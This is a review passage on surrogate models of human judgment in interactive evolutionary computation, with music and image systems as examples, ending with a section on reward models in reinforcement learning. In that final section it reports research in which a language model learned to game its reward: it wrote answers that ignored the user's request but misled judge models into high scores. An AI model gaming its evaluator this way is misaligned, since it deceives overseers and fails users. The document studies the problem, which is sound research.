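Wang and Takagi (2005), in *Evaluation of User Fatigue Reduction Through IEC Rating-Scale Mapping*, correct for the moving scale in the way described earlier, by having the user rate some candidates again in the next generation. With several carried-over candidates, the program shifts all the new ratings by their average change:

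*F* = *f* + (1/*l*) Σ (*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ)

Here *f* is a candidate's rating in the new generation and *F* is its converted rating. The *l* carried-over candidates received ratings *aₖ* in the old generation and *bₖ* in the new one.

For example, suppose three outfits get ratings of 5, 4 and 4 in one generation and 3, 3 and 2 in the next. Their ratings have fallen by 1.67 points on average, so the program adds 1.67 to every rating in the second generation. A new outfit with a rating of 5 gets a converted score of 6.67, which puts it above the earlier outfit that also got a 5.

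The conversion works whether the ratings fell because the new outfits are better or because the user has become stricter. It fails if the user has started to care about something else, because some outfits' ratings should then rise and others should fall.

Wang and Takagi tested the method on seven standard mathematical functions, with a simulated user that rated candidates relative to one another on a five-level scale. In each generation, a neural network trained on all past ratings scored 200 candidates, and the simulated user rated the 20 it scored best. Over 20 generations, the search with converted ratings approached the optimum faster on all seven functions than a search with unconverted ratings or one without the neural network.

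In a follow-up, *User Fatigue Reduction by an Absolute Rating Data-trained Predictor in IEC*, Wang, Wang and Takagi (2006) varied the number of candidates carried over on one of the functions. Carrying over two to five of the 20 worked better than six to ten, probably because each old candidate takes the place of a new one. They chose three for their other tests.

But this simulated user made no random errors. Suppose a person's ratings of the same outfit vary with a standard deviation of half a point. With three carried-over outfits, each conversion then has a standard error of about 0.4 points. If the errors are independent, the combined standard error grows to about 0.8 points after four conversions and 1.2 after nine, on a scale with only five levels. Carrying over ten outfits would nearly halve the error, so the best number to carry over may be higher for people than for the simulated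 user.

Wang and colleagues then tested the method with people searching a database of 1,486 fashion images. Five women looked for images that seemed "light", "heavy" or "energetic". They searched for each word twice, once with the predictor and once without it, and each search lasted five generations of 20 images. Six other women then judged how many images in each pair of results fitted the word. The five searchers and six judges gave 30 comparisons per word.

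One system won 22 of these comparisons and lost 6 for "light", 25 and 3 for "heavy", and 24 and 3 for "energetic". The rest were ties. The researchers report that the system with the predictor did significantly better for all three words, but the column definitions in the paper's results table assign the larger numbers to the system without it. The labels are probably swapped, since four of the five searchers said they were more satisfied and less tired with the predictor. The test statistic for "light" is also inconsistent with the counts. The paper gives 13.83, but the formula that reproduces the other two statistics gives 8.04, which is still above the significance threshold of 3.84.

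More seriously, the test treated the 30 comparisons for each word as independent, although they came from only five pairs of searches. If one woman happened to do better with the predictor, all six judges were likely to notice. If each searcher counted once, even a result of five out of five would not be significant, because it would occur by chance 6 per cent of the time in a two-sided test.

The human test also had no version with unconverted ratings, so any benefit could have come from having a predictor rather than from converting the ratings. A session gave the neural network at most 80 ratings before the last screen, and the program described each image by 169 features. Pei and Takagi identify this shortage of data as the main obstacle to modeling users with neural networks.

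### Better predictions without less fatigue

Takagi's survey includes a warning against inferring reduced fatigue from good results in simulation. Takagi recounts that the program that sorted faces by predicted rating ordered them significantly better than chance in simulated tests but did not significantly reduce people's fatigue. Its predictions also failed in the human test, as described earlier, so the result does not show whether an accurate ordering would have reduced fatigue.

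A second method had a similar result. It fits a simple surface with a single peak to the rated candidates, calculates where the peak is, and replaces the worst candidate with one from that point. Pei and Takagi call this a low-risk method because a bad estimate wastes only one place on the screen. It made searches significantly faster on seven mathematical functions, especially in the early generations, but it did not significantly reduce fatigue when people used it to draw faces. Takagi notes that face drawing was the only task tested.

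In the fashion experiment, everyone rated 100 images in each search whether or not the predictor was on, so a faster search did not let them stop sooner. It could still improve the images or make the work less frustrating. The women's reports of less fatigue may therefore reflect their satisfaction with the results.

A better experiment would let people stop when they were satisfied. It would measure how many candidates they examined with and without the surrogate. It would also need an independent check of the results, because a tired user may accept a worse one. Two of the recent human trials described earlier, on headphones in 2025 and on simulated creatures in 2026, do not provide this comparison, because participants made the choices themselves and no surrogate learned from them.

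### Borrowing other people's judgments

A surrogate that has to learn a new user's taste may not be ready until the session is nearly over. Henmi, Iwashita and Takagi (2006), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation with Evaluation Characteristics of Multi-IEC Users*, propose starting with neural networks trained on earlier users. After each generation, the program compares the new user's ratings with each stored model's predictions for the same candidates. It chooses the closest model, uses it to score a larger population and shows the user the best candidates. It can choose a different model in the next generation, and it switches to the new user's own model once that model has learned enough.

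Tests of the search used only simulated users. Each stored model used the same kind of preference function as the current user, but with its peaks shifted. With ten stored models and 200 candidates per generation, small shifts made the search faster, while large ones could make it worse.

For each task, 10 or 11 real people rated the same 15 designs on a five-level scale. The distance between their ratings measured how similar the people were, with 0.2 corresponding to a typical difference of one point.

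| Task | People | Average distance | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micromachines | 11 | 0.228 | 1.1 |
| Lighting that suits a film heroine | 10 | 0.298 | 1.5 |
| Logos, by coolness | 10 | 0.352 | 1.8 |
| Logos, by desirability | 10 | 0.383 | 1.9 |

Henmi and colleagues compare these distances with those in the simulation and conclude that borrowed models should help with micromachines and lighting but not with logos. Two people who rated at random, using all five levels equally often, would have a distance of about 0.4, so for logos another person's ratings may be little better than random.

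The distance is a crude measure, however, because it treats differences in strictness as differences in taste. If one person rates four logos 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the distance is 0.2, but they rank the logos identically. Both people's models would lead the search to the same logo. The average also hides any groups of people with similar tastes. The program needs only one good match among its ten models, and it might find one even if most people disagree.

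Borrowed models seem to work best where people agree, but interactive evolution is least necessary there. Micromachine experts agree well enough for four rules to predict most of their scores. People disagree most about logos, and such disagreement is the main reason to ask each user. Henmi and colleagues suggest hearing-aid fitting as a promising use, because a clinic could collect ratings from many earlier patients. Its success would depend on how similarly people with similar hearing loss rate the same settings, which the researchers did not measure.

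Gong, Yang and colleagues (2012), in *Applying knowledge of users with similar preference to construct surrogate models*, borrow individual ratings instead of whole models. Their fashion design method uses collaborative filtering to find earlier users who liked the same garment features as the current user. It then adds some of the designs those users rated to the current user's training data, with priority for similar users and ratings with higher confidence. The researchers report that this improved the search's ability to explore and greatly reduced fatigue.

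A model trained partly on other users' ratings reflects a mixture of people's preferences. If it learns from 40 of the user's own ratings and 160 borrowed ones, weighted equally, four-fifths of its data describes what other people like. The more unusual a preference is, the less the borrowed ratings help and the more they mislead. Someone who shares a group's taste in colours but dislikes its favourite collar may have to reject that collar repeatedly before the model stops scoring it highly.

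The user may also have no chance to correct the model. If earlier users disliked asymmetrical dresses, the model will give such dresses low scores and the program will rarely show them, so a new user who would have loved one may never see one to rate. The program may even rate the match between the model and the user as good, because it compares ratings only for dresses that the user has seen. Even if the user approves of a dress on the last screen, other people's preferences determined which dresses were shown.

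The same question applies to the micromachine predictor, which the researchers tuned to one expert's scores. Inexperienced users disagreed with it about 40 per cent of the time. Engineers may still want beginners to follow an expert's standards, because a beam that is likely to fail is a bad choice even if the user likes it. Following someone else's standards is harder to justify when users are judging dress designs.

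### Using uncertain and missing ratings

Most surrogates in evolutionary computation learn from exact fitness values. Sun, Gong and colleagues (2013) point out in *A New Surrogate-Assisted Interactive Genetic Algorithm With Weighted Semisupervised Learning* that surrogates in interactive evolution must instead handle uncertain human ratings, such as the ranges described earlier. Their semi-supervised model learns from both rated and unrated candidates.

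In a simple form of semi-supervised learning, the program trains a model on the rated dresses and uses it to predict ratings for some of the others. It then adds its most confident predictions to the training data and trains the model again. Unrated dresses require no effort from the user, and the program can use them to find which designs resemble one another. If the dresses fall into clear groups, a few ratings may be enough to estimate how much the user likes each group.

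The predicted ratings add no new information about the user's taste, though. If a model wrongly predicts that the user likes high collars, it will give high ratings to more dresses with high collars, and training on those ratings will make it more confident in the error. Giving the user's own ratings more weight can limit this feedback, but only new ratings from the user can reveal the error.

A later method also accounts for how reliable each rating is. In *Weighted Multi-output Gaussian Process-based Surrogate of Interactive Genetic Algorithm*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2014) estimate the noise in each interval rating and use it to decide how much that rating influences the model. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives a measure of confidence with each prediction, and the program uses both to estimate fitness and select candidates. On noisy test functions and a clothing-design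 task, they found that the surrogate followed the user's preferences better, misled the search less and led to satisfactory designs sooner.

Interval ratings could help with fatigue if people gave wider ranges as they became less sure. Under a common weighting scheme, a rating's influence falls with the square of its uncertainty, so a range of 20 points would count only a twenty-fifth as much as a range of 4. But a tired person may enter the same narrow range every time because it takes less thought, and the program would then give careless ratings full weight.

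### Narrowing the search space

Another way to reduce the number of judgments is to search only among plausible candidates. *Deep Interactive Evolution* (Bontrager, Lin and colleagues, 2018) does this with a generative adversarial network, in which one part learns to produce images and another learns to tell them apart from real photographs. After training on photographs of shoes, for example, the network can turn almost any list of 20 numbers, used as the genotype, into a picture of a shoe.

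The user sees 20 images and selects any number of them. The program combines and mutates the lists of numbers that encode the selected images, and adds at least two new random images to each generation. The user sets the mutation strength with a slider. The program uses no surrogate model of the user's taste, so the search cannot exploit errors in one.

Sixteen volunteers tried to recreate a picture of a shoe and then a face, using at least ten generations for each. They rated their success at 3.8 for shoes and 2.2 for faces on a five-point scale. Many found a close match for the shoe within a few generations and continued only because the instructions required it. Faces kept improving for longer. When the volunteers later chose their favourites from the images they had selected, the favourite face came on average 79 per cent of the way through the search, compared with 56 per cent for shoes.

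Faces may be harder partly because people notice small differences in them, but the targets also came from different sources. The network had generated the target shoe image, so some list of 20 numbers was certain to reproduce it. Volunteers could choose any public-domain photograph or one of themselves as the target face, and the network may have been unable to produce a close likeness, however many generations they ran.

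Bontrager and colleagues argue that recreating a target is difficult with traditional interactive evolution, but their experiment had no group using a traditional system. It also tested whether people could reach a given image, not whether they could find one they liked. Some volunteers were tempted to abandon the target for more interesting images, and others were frustrated by how little control they had.

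Part of this frustration came from the program's design. It mutated even the selected images before showing them again, so a user could lose the best one so far. Volunteers asked for a way to keep their best images and for a button to replace the random ones. Bontrager and colleagues observe that people explored more cautiously because they could not save their progress. Either feature could reduce the number of judgments a user has to make, without any model of the user.

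This method has its own form of distribution shift. The network learned to generate images from random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, but repeated mutation increases their spread. Without selection, the strongest mutation setting would raise the standard deviation to about 2.4 after ten generations. Bontrager and colleagues noticed more visual flaws the longer an image evolved, and think this mismatch is the likely cause. They suggest combining images in a way that keeps the numbers within the range used in training.

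## Experience from music and image systems

Some people who built interactive music or art programs used them for years, and their reports describe in detail what went wrong and what they changed. The reports are weaker evidence about causes, because the builder was often also the main user and judge of the results, and few builders compared two versions of a program under the same conditions.

### Two keys for a jazz soloist

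GenJam, short for Genetic Jammer, improvises jazz solos alongside its builder, the trumpeter and computing teacher John Biles. Biles (1999) explains in *Life with GenJam* that the program stores 64 measures and 48 phrases, each phrase a list of four measures. A measure has eight slots, each with a new note, a rest or an instruction to hold the previous note. The program takes its pitches from a scale that suits the current chord, so it can't play a note that is wrong under music theory. It improvises by stringing phrases together at random.

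A listener, whom Biles calls the mentor, trains a soloist by typing "g" for good or "b" for bad while the music plays. Each key press adds or subtracts a point for both the measure and the phrase, with a short delay to allow for the mentor's reaction time. In each generation, the program replaces half of each population with the offspring of higher-scoring members.

A user can look over 20 pictures in a few seconds, but music has to play through. At 120 beats a minute, hearing all 48 phrases once takes more than six minutes. Even professional music teachers had trouble giving opinions continuously during a performance. People who were not musicians, did not like jazz and did not work with computers seldom lasted more than one tune, often because they did not know enough about the music to have an opinion.

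The resulting scores were crude. Some mentors typed on every beat, some tapped rapidly without following the rhythm, and others pressed a key once every several measures. In one of Biles's examples, a phrase that scored 25 contains a measure that scored −9. He had tried separate keys for measures and phrases, but mentors couldn't decide quickly enough which they were judging. Mentors still tended to report that successive generations sounded better. Biles attributes this to evolutionary search's tolerance of noisy scores, since good material only has to score higher than bad, whether by one point or by 30.

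But the soloists might have improved without any feedback. Biles began to suspect this when a musically capable mentor liked what he heard but doubted that his feedback was responsible. In a 1994 test without feedback, the soloists had sounded little better after dozens of generations than at the start. Biles had since improved the program's operators, which create, combine and alter phrases. When he repeated the test, the soloists sounded good from the beginning, though they seldom produced the "really nice moments" of well-trained ones.

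Biles also had mentors train several soloists to sound bad, and these got steadily worse. The mentors' judgments could therefore steer the music, even though the operators now shaped much of it. These trials were informal, and Biles reports no blind listening test.

### Neural networks trained on people's scores

Biles, Anderson and Loggi (1996), in *Neural network fitness functions for a musical IGA*, tried training a surrogate on earlier mentors' scores to relieve the mentor. They used cascade correlation, a method that starts with a small neural network and adds units as it learns. They report that the approach failed.

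In the later tutorial *Evolutionary Music*, Biles (2004) gives general reasons why neural networks seldom work as musical fitness functions. They rarely generalise beyond their training examples, the features they use miss what makes music good, and they ignore context. Context matters a great deal in GenJam because the same measure can follow different measures and sound over different chords.

GenJam's scoring method probably made learning even harder. A measure's total depends on how often the program happened to play it and how fast the mentor typed, so two measures that mentors liked equally could score 2 and 20. Breeding can work with such scores as long as most good measures score higher than most bad ones, but a network has to predict the score itself from the notes.

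GP-Music, a program that evolves short tunes, had more success. Johanson built it in two master's projects at the University of Birmingham, the first in 1997 (*GP Music System Page*). Johanson and Poli (1998), in *GP-Music*, report that a user could evolve pleasant tunes with 200 ratings, 20 in each of 10 generations. They then trained a neural network on one user's ratings and used it to rate up to 500 tunes in each of 50 generations. The best tunes from these longer runs were also pleasant, but generally not as nice as those evolved directly from a person's ratings.

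The network could make 125 times as many judgments as the person and still produce worse music. The theory section's calculation for random candidates gives a rough idea of how accurate the network needed to be. The best of 200 candidates is on average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 25,000 is 4.1 above it. A network choosing from the larger set therefore does better than a perfectly consistent person choosing from the smaller one only if its scores correlate with the person's taste at more than about 0.67. Biles points out that all the notes in GP-Music's tunes had the same length, so the task was a simple one.

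Image systems had similar difficulties. In *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994) tried five kinds of neural network to learn a user's preferences from interactive sessions and then evolve similar images automatically. They report both successes and shortcomings.

Later researchers emphasised the shortcomings. Machado, Romero and Manaris (2007), in *Experiments in Computational Aesthetics*, cite an error of 0.20 for the best network on new images. This is only a sixth lower than the 0.24 expected from random scores with the same distribution as the training scores.

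Norton, Heath and Ventura, in *Finding Creativity in an Artificial Artist*, attribute the poor result to the input. Baluja and colleagues gave the network every pixel of each picture, but the user had judged few pictures relative to the number of pixels. Even a 50-by-50 picture has 2,500 pixels, or 7,500 values if it is in colour. A network trained on a few hundred examples can easily find patterns in that many values that have nothing to do with the user's taste.

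Machado and colleagues raise another objection, which would apply even if the network had learned the user's taste perfectly. All of its training pictures came from earlier interactive runs, so a search guided by it would probably lead back to pictures like those the user had already seen. This would suit someone who wanted more of the same, but most people use such a program to find something new.

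A later student project, *Using Recurrent Neural Networks to Judge Fitness in Musical Genetic Algorithms* (2017), tried the idea again with a program based on the original GenJam. A recurrent network reads notes in order and carries information forward from earlier ones, so it can use at least some of the context that Biles found missing. The project compared the network with human feedback in sessions with participants and concluded that recurrent networks can effectively replace the mentor but still have many weaknesses.

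### Sharing the work among listeners

Biles also tried to spread the judging over more people. *GenJam Populi* (Biles and Eign, 1995) describes a technology fair where passers-by took turns training one soloist. Each person stayed for between one chorus and about a dozen solos, and together they produced about 15 generations in one day. The soloist then performed three pieces in the closing recital. No one had to listen all day, but the finished soloist reflected a mixture of tastes that may not have matched anyone's.

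At other events, a whole audience judged the music at once. People held up the green side of a card when they liked it and the red side when they didn't, and Biles typed "g" or "b" according to the colours he saw. He and Eign later built button boxes that sent each person's judgments straight to the program. They hoped that feedback from several people would be faster and more reliable, though they called this assumption naive.

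Having a group listen to the same phrase together can make the ratings more reliable, but the program still gets through no more phrases per minute. Giving the listeners different phrases would let them judge more, but each phrase's rating would then depend on fewer opinions.

Audiences also lost patience quickly. By 1999, Biles was training a new soloist over two to four tunes, with one generation per tune, and stopping when people seemed restless. Two to four generations is well below the usual limit for one person. The main benefit of using an audience may have been social, since people who were reluctant to train a soloist alone usually joined in with a group.

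In DarwinTunes, 6,931 people rated short loops of sound that evolved for 2,513 generations (MacCallum et al., 2012, *Evolution of Music by Public Choice*). This is more than 100 times as many generations as one user usually manages. The loops quickly became more musical, partly because pleasing chords and rhythms evolved, but progress later slowed.

MacCallum and colleagues attribute most of the slowdown to less faithful inheritance. As the loops improved, their offspring became less likely to keep the qualities listeners had liked. For example, if a loop sounds good because its rhythm fits its melody, an offspring that inherits only one of the two may sound worse than either parent. By then, the main obstacle was the way the program made offspring rather than a shortage of judgments, so a surrogate that supplied unlimited judgments would not have removed it.

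### GenJam without a mentor

Biles had already begun to rely on better operators, because part of GenJam's performance left no time for judging. Jazz musicians often "trade fours", taking turns to improvise for four measures. When Biles plays his four, the program converts them to its own format, alters them and immediately plays the result. Biles (2000) explains in *GenJam in Perspective* that fitness is not used in these exchanges. The alterations are standard ways of developing a melody, such as shifting it up or down, turning it upside down or playing it backwards. If the human plays well, the answer usually sounds good too.

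GenJam's longer solos were less successful. Biles found their ideas competent but seldom compelling, and attributed this to the starting material. *GenJam in Transition* (Biles, 2002) reports that the program no longer uses explicit fitness scores. It now starts from licks, which are phrases that musicians already use. Biles converted licks by hand from a published collection, *1001 Jazz Licks*, and stored them by style. For each soloist, the program picks 16 four-measure licks, which supply all 64 measures. These licks become the first 16 phrases, and the program makes the other 32 by combining licks in a way that preserves the intervals between notes.

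The soloist can also change during a performance. When Biles plays a measure that the program's rules accept as good enough, the program finds the stored measure whose first and last notes match it best. It then combines the two and replaces the stored measure with the offspring that fits best in the same place. During a tune, the soloist's playing becomes more like Biles's.

Even without fitness scores, the system still depended on human judgment. Other people had chosen the licks for the collection, and Biles decided which combinations and alterations were musical. But nobody approves a new phrase before the audience hears it. That is acceptable in jazz because a weak phrase lasts only a few seconds. The same reason doesn't apply when a search is used to choose a hearing-aid setting or a program to run on someone's computer.

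Dropping fitness also helped preserve variety. Most searches look for one good candidate, but a GenJam soloist needs dozens of different phrases that work together. Selecting the highest-scoring phrases tends to make them all more alike, until the solo repeats one idea. Biles calls this "the lick that ate my solo". When every phrase is at least acceptable, choosing parents at random keeps the phrases more varied.

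The drawback of this approach is that the program takes fewer risks. Biles says he prefers music that is always competent to music that is occasionally brilliant, and warns that musically sensible mutations may be too safe. He does not report a listening test that compares mentor-trained soloists with the new ones, so we don't know whether the new ones still produce the "really nice moments". In the tutorial, he argues both for and against the view that GenJam still counts as evolutionary computation.

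### Removing poor pictures

A less drastic approach keeps the human judge but removes the worst candidates first. Machado, Cardoso and colleagues (2005) did this in *Partially Interactive Evolutionary Artists* using NEvAr, a program that, like Sims's, evolves pictures from equations. Users wasted time on the early generations because many of the pictures were blank or looked like random noise.

The program checks each equation before drawing it and rejects three kinds. An equation with neither of the coordinates *x* and *y* would make every pixel the same colour, one with only *x* or only *y* would produce horizontal or vertical stripes, and one whose outermost function generates noise would produce only noise. The program draws the remaining pictures, compresses them as JPEG files, and estimates each picture's complexity by dividing the compression error by the compression ratio. Plain pictures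 compress well with little error, so they score low, while noisy ones score high. The program typically discards pictures that score outside the range from 1 to 5, but users can change these limits.

Machado and colleagues call the filter extremely efficient but do not report how many pictures it removed. If it rejected 40 of every 100, a user who made 200 judgments would cover about 333 candidates. This saving is useful but far too small for a search of 20,000. It also shrinks during the session, because blank and noisy pictures become rarer as evolution proceeds.

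Rejecting bad pictures is probably easier than ranking good ones. Blank and noisy pictures fail in a few recognisable ways, and nearly everyone dislikes them, so a simple rule can find them without data about the user. Good pictures differ in many more ways, and people disagree about which is best. Passing or failing 20 pictures also takes only 20 yes-or-no decisions, far fewer than the comparisons needed to rank them. A ranking model also has to tell the best candidates apart, where its predictions are least informative.

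A filter's mistakes also tend to do less damage than a surrogate's. If a filter passes a bad picture, the user sees it and rejects it. If a surrogate overrates the same picture, the search may breed from it for many generations before the user sees any of the results. A filter also treats all pictures within its limits equally, so it doesn't steer the search among them. Removing good pictures is a more serious mistake. For example, someone who loves plain fields of colour would have to widen the limits to see any.

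NEvAr also lets users store good pictures and start new searches from them. The user selects a picture, and the program retrieves the stored pictures closest to it in complexity. This reuses approval the user has already given, but it works only if the collection contains something suitable. A search for pictures like a Van Gogh gave poor results because the collection had none like it.

### Judging one population in six

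Machado and colleagues went beyond filtering and let NEvAr run for several generations without the user. Their fitness formula rewards pictures that look complex but have a structure that another compression method, fractal compression, can describe compactly. Users can set a preferred value for each part of the formula. For the complexity *A* of a picture and a preferred complexity *p*, the program uses:

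*A*′ = max(0, *p* − |*A* − *p*|)

If the preferred complexity is 5, a picture with a complexity of 5 gets 5 points, one with a complexity of 3 or 7 gets 3, and one with a complexity of 10 or more gets none. The search therefore can't keep raising its score by making pictures more complex.

In one run, the user judged only the 5th, 11th and 17th populations. Machado and colleagues considered the 20th population of this run clearly better than the 3rd population of a fully interactive run, which had taken the same effort. They also considered it comparable to the interactive run's 20th population, which had taken nearly seven times as many rounds of judging. The automatic formula ignored colour, but the user's three rounds of judging were enough to keep the colours attractive.

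They illustrate this with one run of each kind and acknowledge their verdict is partly subjective. They also warn that the method works only if the user returns often enough, because the fully automatic version tended to settle too early on one type of picture.

Machado and colleagues suggested several reasons for the good results but did not test them separately. In long interactive sessions, they and other users were tempted to reward whatever looked new, which made the search wander. With several automatic generations between judgments, the pictures changed more before users saw them again, so users took longer to tire of a style. The formula also applied the same standard throughout, whatever the user's mood.

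### Training a classifier on the pictures that fooled it

The same group also built neural networks to recognise artistic styles. Each network received 198 measurements of a picture, mostly of its complexity and colours, instead of raw pixels. On 802 works by six painters, it identified the right painter for 93 to 96.7 per cent of the pictures it had not trained on. Always guessing Picasso, who painted the most works in the set, would have been right about 32 per cent of the time. The measurements clearly captured style, but predicting how much someone will like a picture is a different task because it has no correct answer.

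In 2007, Machado and colleagues trained a classifier of this kind to distinguish 3,322 works by well-known painters from random pictures made by NEvAr. They then evolved new pictures, giving higher fitness to those that the network classified as paintings. After each run, they added the evolved pictures to the NEvAr set and retrained the network. Norton and colleagues report that Machado's team repeated this process twelve times.

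In every round, evolution found pictures that the network classified as paintings. Some might resemble paintings, but the network can also classify a picture as a painting because it resembles neither of the two kinds of picture in the training data. The network learned only to separate those two kinds, so its classification of anything else can be close to arbitrary.

Suppose the first network learns mainly that paintings have duller colours than NEvAr's pictures. Dull stripes can then score well. Once those stripes are in the NEvAr set, dull colours no longer separate the groups, and the retrained network may rely on fine texture instead. Each round of retraining corrects the last mistake, so the next run has to exploit a different one, in this case perhaps by producing textured noise.

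This was useful to Machado and colleagues because they wanted a program that kept changing its style. Norton and colleagues say that the style did change dramatically. The experiment is a warning for anyone who wants to filter candidates, because blank pictures are easy to remove when they turn up by accident, but rejection becomes much harder when the search breeds from whatever the filter scores most highly.

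Retraining also took little effort because it needed no human judgments. Every picture NEvAr made counted as an example of what to avoid, even if people might have liked it. A surrogate for a user's taste can't be corrected this way, because a picture with a high predicted score may be exactly what the user wants, and someone has to look at it to find out. The experiment produced more than 30,000 pictures. Machado and colleagues published them on a DVD but conceded that there were probably too many to inspect closely. Viewing 30,000 pictures for five seconds each would take nearly 42 hours.

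## Experiments on learned reward models under strong optimization

Reinforcement learning researchers use the same design at a much larger scale to train AI systems. A program called an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. A formula usually supplies the reward, as a fitness function does in evolutionary search. When nobody can write such a formula, a reward model trained on people's judgments can take its place. In this section, a judgment means one comparison of two candidates.

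### Comparing clips of behaviour

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents this way to control simulated robots and play Atari games. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and either picks the one in which better things happen, calls a tie, or declines to compare them. The program fits the reward model to these choices, and the agent trains on the model's predicted reward. The person then compares clips of the agent's new behaviour. The Approximate User follows the same cycle, with 25 generations of evolution in place of the agent's training.

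The reward model is a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which a clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards for its steps. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. Even if one clip is far better, the predicted probability that people choose it is therefore only 95 per cent, so a careless click does less damage.

For each Atari game, people made 5,500 comparisons while the agent trained for 50 million steps. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so people saw at most 275,000 steps, roughly half of one per cent of the agent's experience. The agents learned to play most of the games to some extent, but often less well than agents trained on the true score. On the robot tasks, which were easier, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task nearly matched those trained on the true reward.

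People took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and each task required between half an hour and five hours of human time. Their comparisons were usually as useful as those computed from the true reward, or somewhat less so, though Christiano and colleagues ran each task only once with human judgments. In less than an hour, they also used 900 of their own comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward.

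They then trained the reward model only on comparisons collected at the start of training, which a program made from the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played the same volley over and over. An untrained player loses many points and wins few, so the early clips probably taught the model more about losing than about winning. The model then had to predict rewards for a style of play missing from its training data, with no new comparisons to correct it. Christiano and colleagues conclude that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

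### A large model in place of the human

Developers later used reward models to train language models, which raised the question of how far training can go before the results get worse. Answering it with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a language model's answers against one of these smaller models and used the gold model's score as the true score.

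They optimized in two ways. In best-of-*n* selection, the language model writes *n* answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself, so that it tends to write answers with higher predicted scores. Gao and colleagues measure the strength of both by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the distribution of answers has not changed and grows as it moves away from the original. For best-of-*n*, it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using the natural logarithm. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the following formulas fit the average true score, *R*:

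*R* = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning

Scores are measured relative to the original language model's average score. α describes how fast the true score rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimization counteracts that rise. Both values differ by method and reward model. The true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) for best-of-*n* and at log *d* = α/β − 1 for reinforcement learning. Beyond the peak, the predicted score keeps rising while the true score falls, which is called overoptimization.

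With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score under best-of-*n* peaks at 1.25, when *d* = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers per prompt. With 60,000 answers, 43 times as many, the score falls to 1.16. Halving β doubles the peak score and moves the peak to nearly 200 billion answers per prompt, far more than anyone would generate.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

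If a reward model's errors are normally distributed and independent of the true score, more search never lowers the expected true score (see the theory section). The fall in true score that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore have another cause, which they think is mainly distribution shift. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

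One example from the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 100, the small model chose a sentence about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 but the gold model scored at −0.34. Out of 30,000, it chose an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Few people would agree that the pothole answer is better, so even the "true" scores in this experiment can be wrong about what a person wants.

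### Model size and amount of data

Larger reward models reached higher true scores before the decline began. The coefficients α and β changed smoothly with reward model size, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, however, α stayed almost constant and the gain came from a smaller β. The size of the language model being optimized mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started from better answers, but the true scores of both peaked at almost the same divergence.

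Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger models did not need many fewer comparisons to pass this threshold, although Gao and colleagues warn that some of their other findings contradict this. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, but training on 8,000 different comparisons did.

They also tried subtracting a penalty from the reward for diverging from the original language model. In their tests, this had the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not give a higher true score at any given divergence.

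Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows in proportion to √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the limit on the KL divergence. *K* should therefore grow with log *M*. A lower limit wastes some of the data, and a higher one risks overoptimization.

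The returns on extra comparisons diminish quickly. If every judged answer is relevant to the prompt, increasing the number of comparisons from 400 to 40,000 raises the upper bound on the gain by only 30 per cent, from 3.7 to 4.8 standard deviations of the true score.

The experiments tested the theory with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true score rose with √log *M* as predicted, even after random errors changed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, log *M* fitted about as well as √log *M*, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula.

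The bound doesn't apply directly to interactive evolution. It assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside the compared pairs, while a surrogate is useful only if it generalises to candidates the user hasn't seen. The random errors were also independent, unlike the drift of a tired user.

### Stronger judges that were easier to deceive

If larger reward models only postpone overoptimization, a different kind of model might prevent it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026) compared "reasoning judges", language models that write out their reasoning before scoring an answer, with models that score it directly. They trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on the scores of a much larger gold judge, then trained other language models using the judges' scores as the reward.

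Among the judges that scored directly, larger ones delayed the decline and raised the peak. But by the end of training, every language model was getting nearly perfect scores from its own judge and falling scores from the gold judge. A penalty for moving away from the original model did not prevent this.

With reasoning judges that had learned from the gold judge's reasoning, the gold judge's scores kept rising. But one of the language models had learned to write answers that didn't do what the user had asked and misled the judge into giving them high scores. The researchers checked more than 100 answers by hand and found the same strategy throughout. It also worked on a different judge model, GPT-4.1, which preferred these answers to a baseline model's in about 90 per cent of the creative-writing tasks in a public benchmark.

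Gao and colleagues had warned that their formulas might fail once models became capable of manipulating the judge. Liu and colleagues' result also exposes a weakness in using a gold model. If the gold model and the reward model can be fooled in the same way, the gold model's score rises while the answers get worse, and only a person who reads them will notice.

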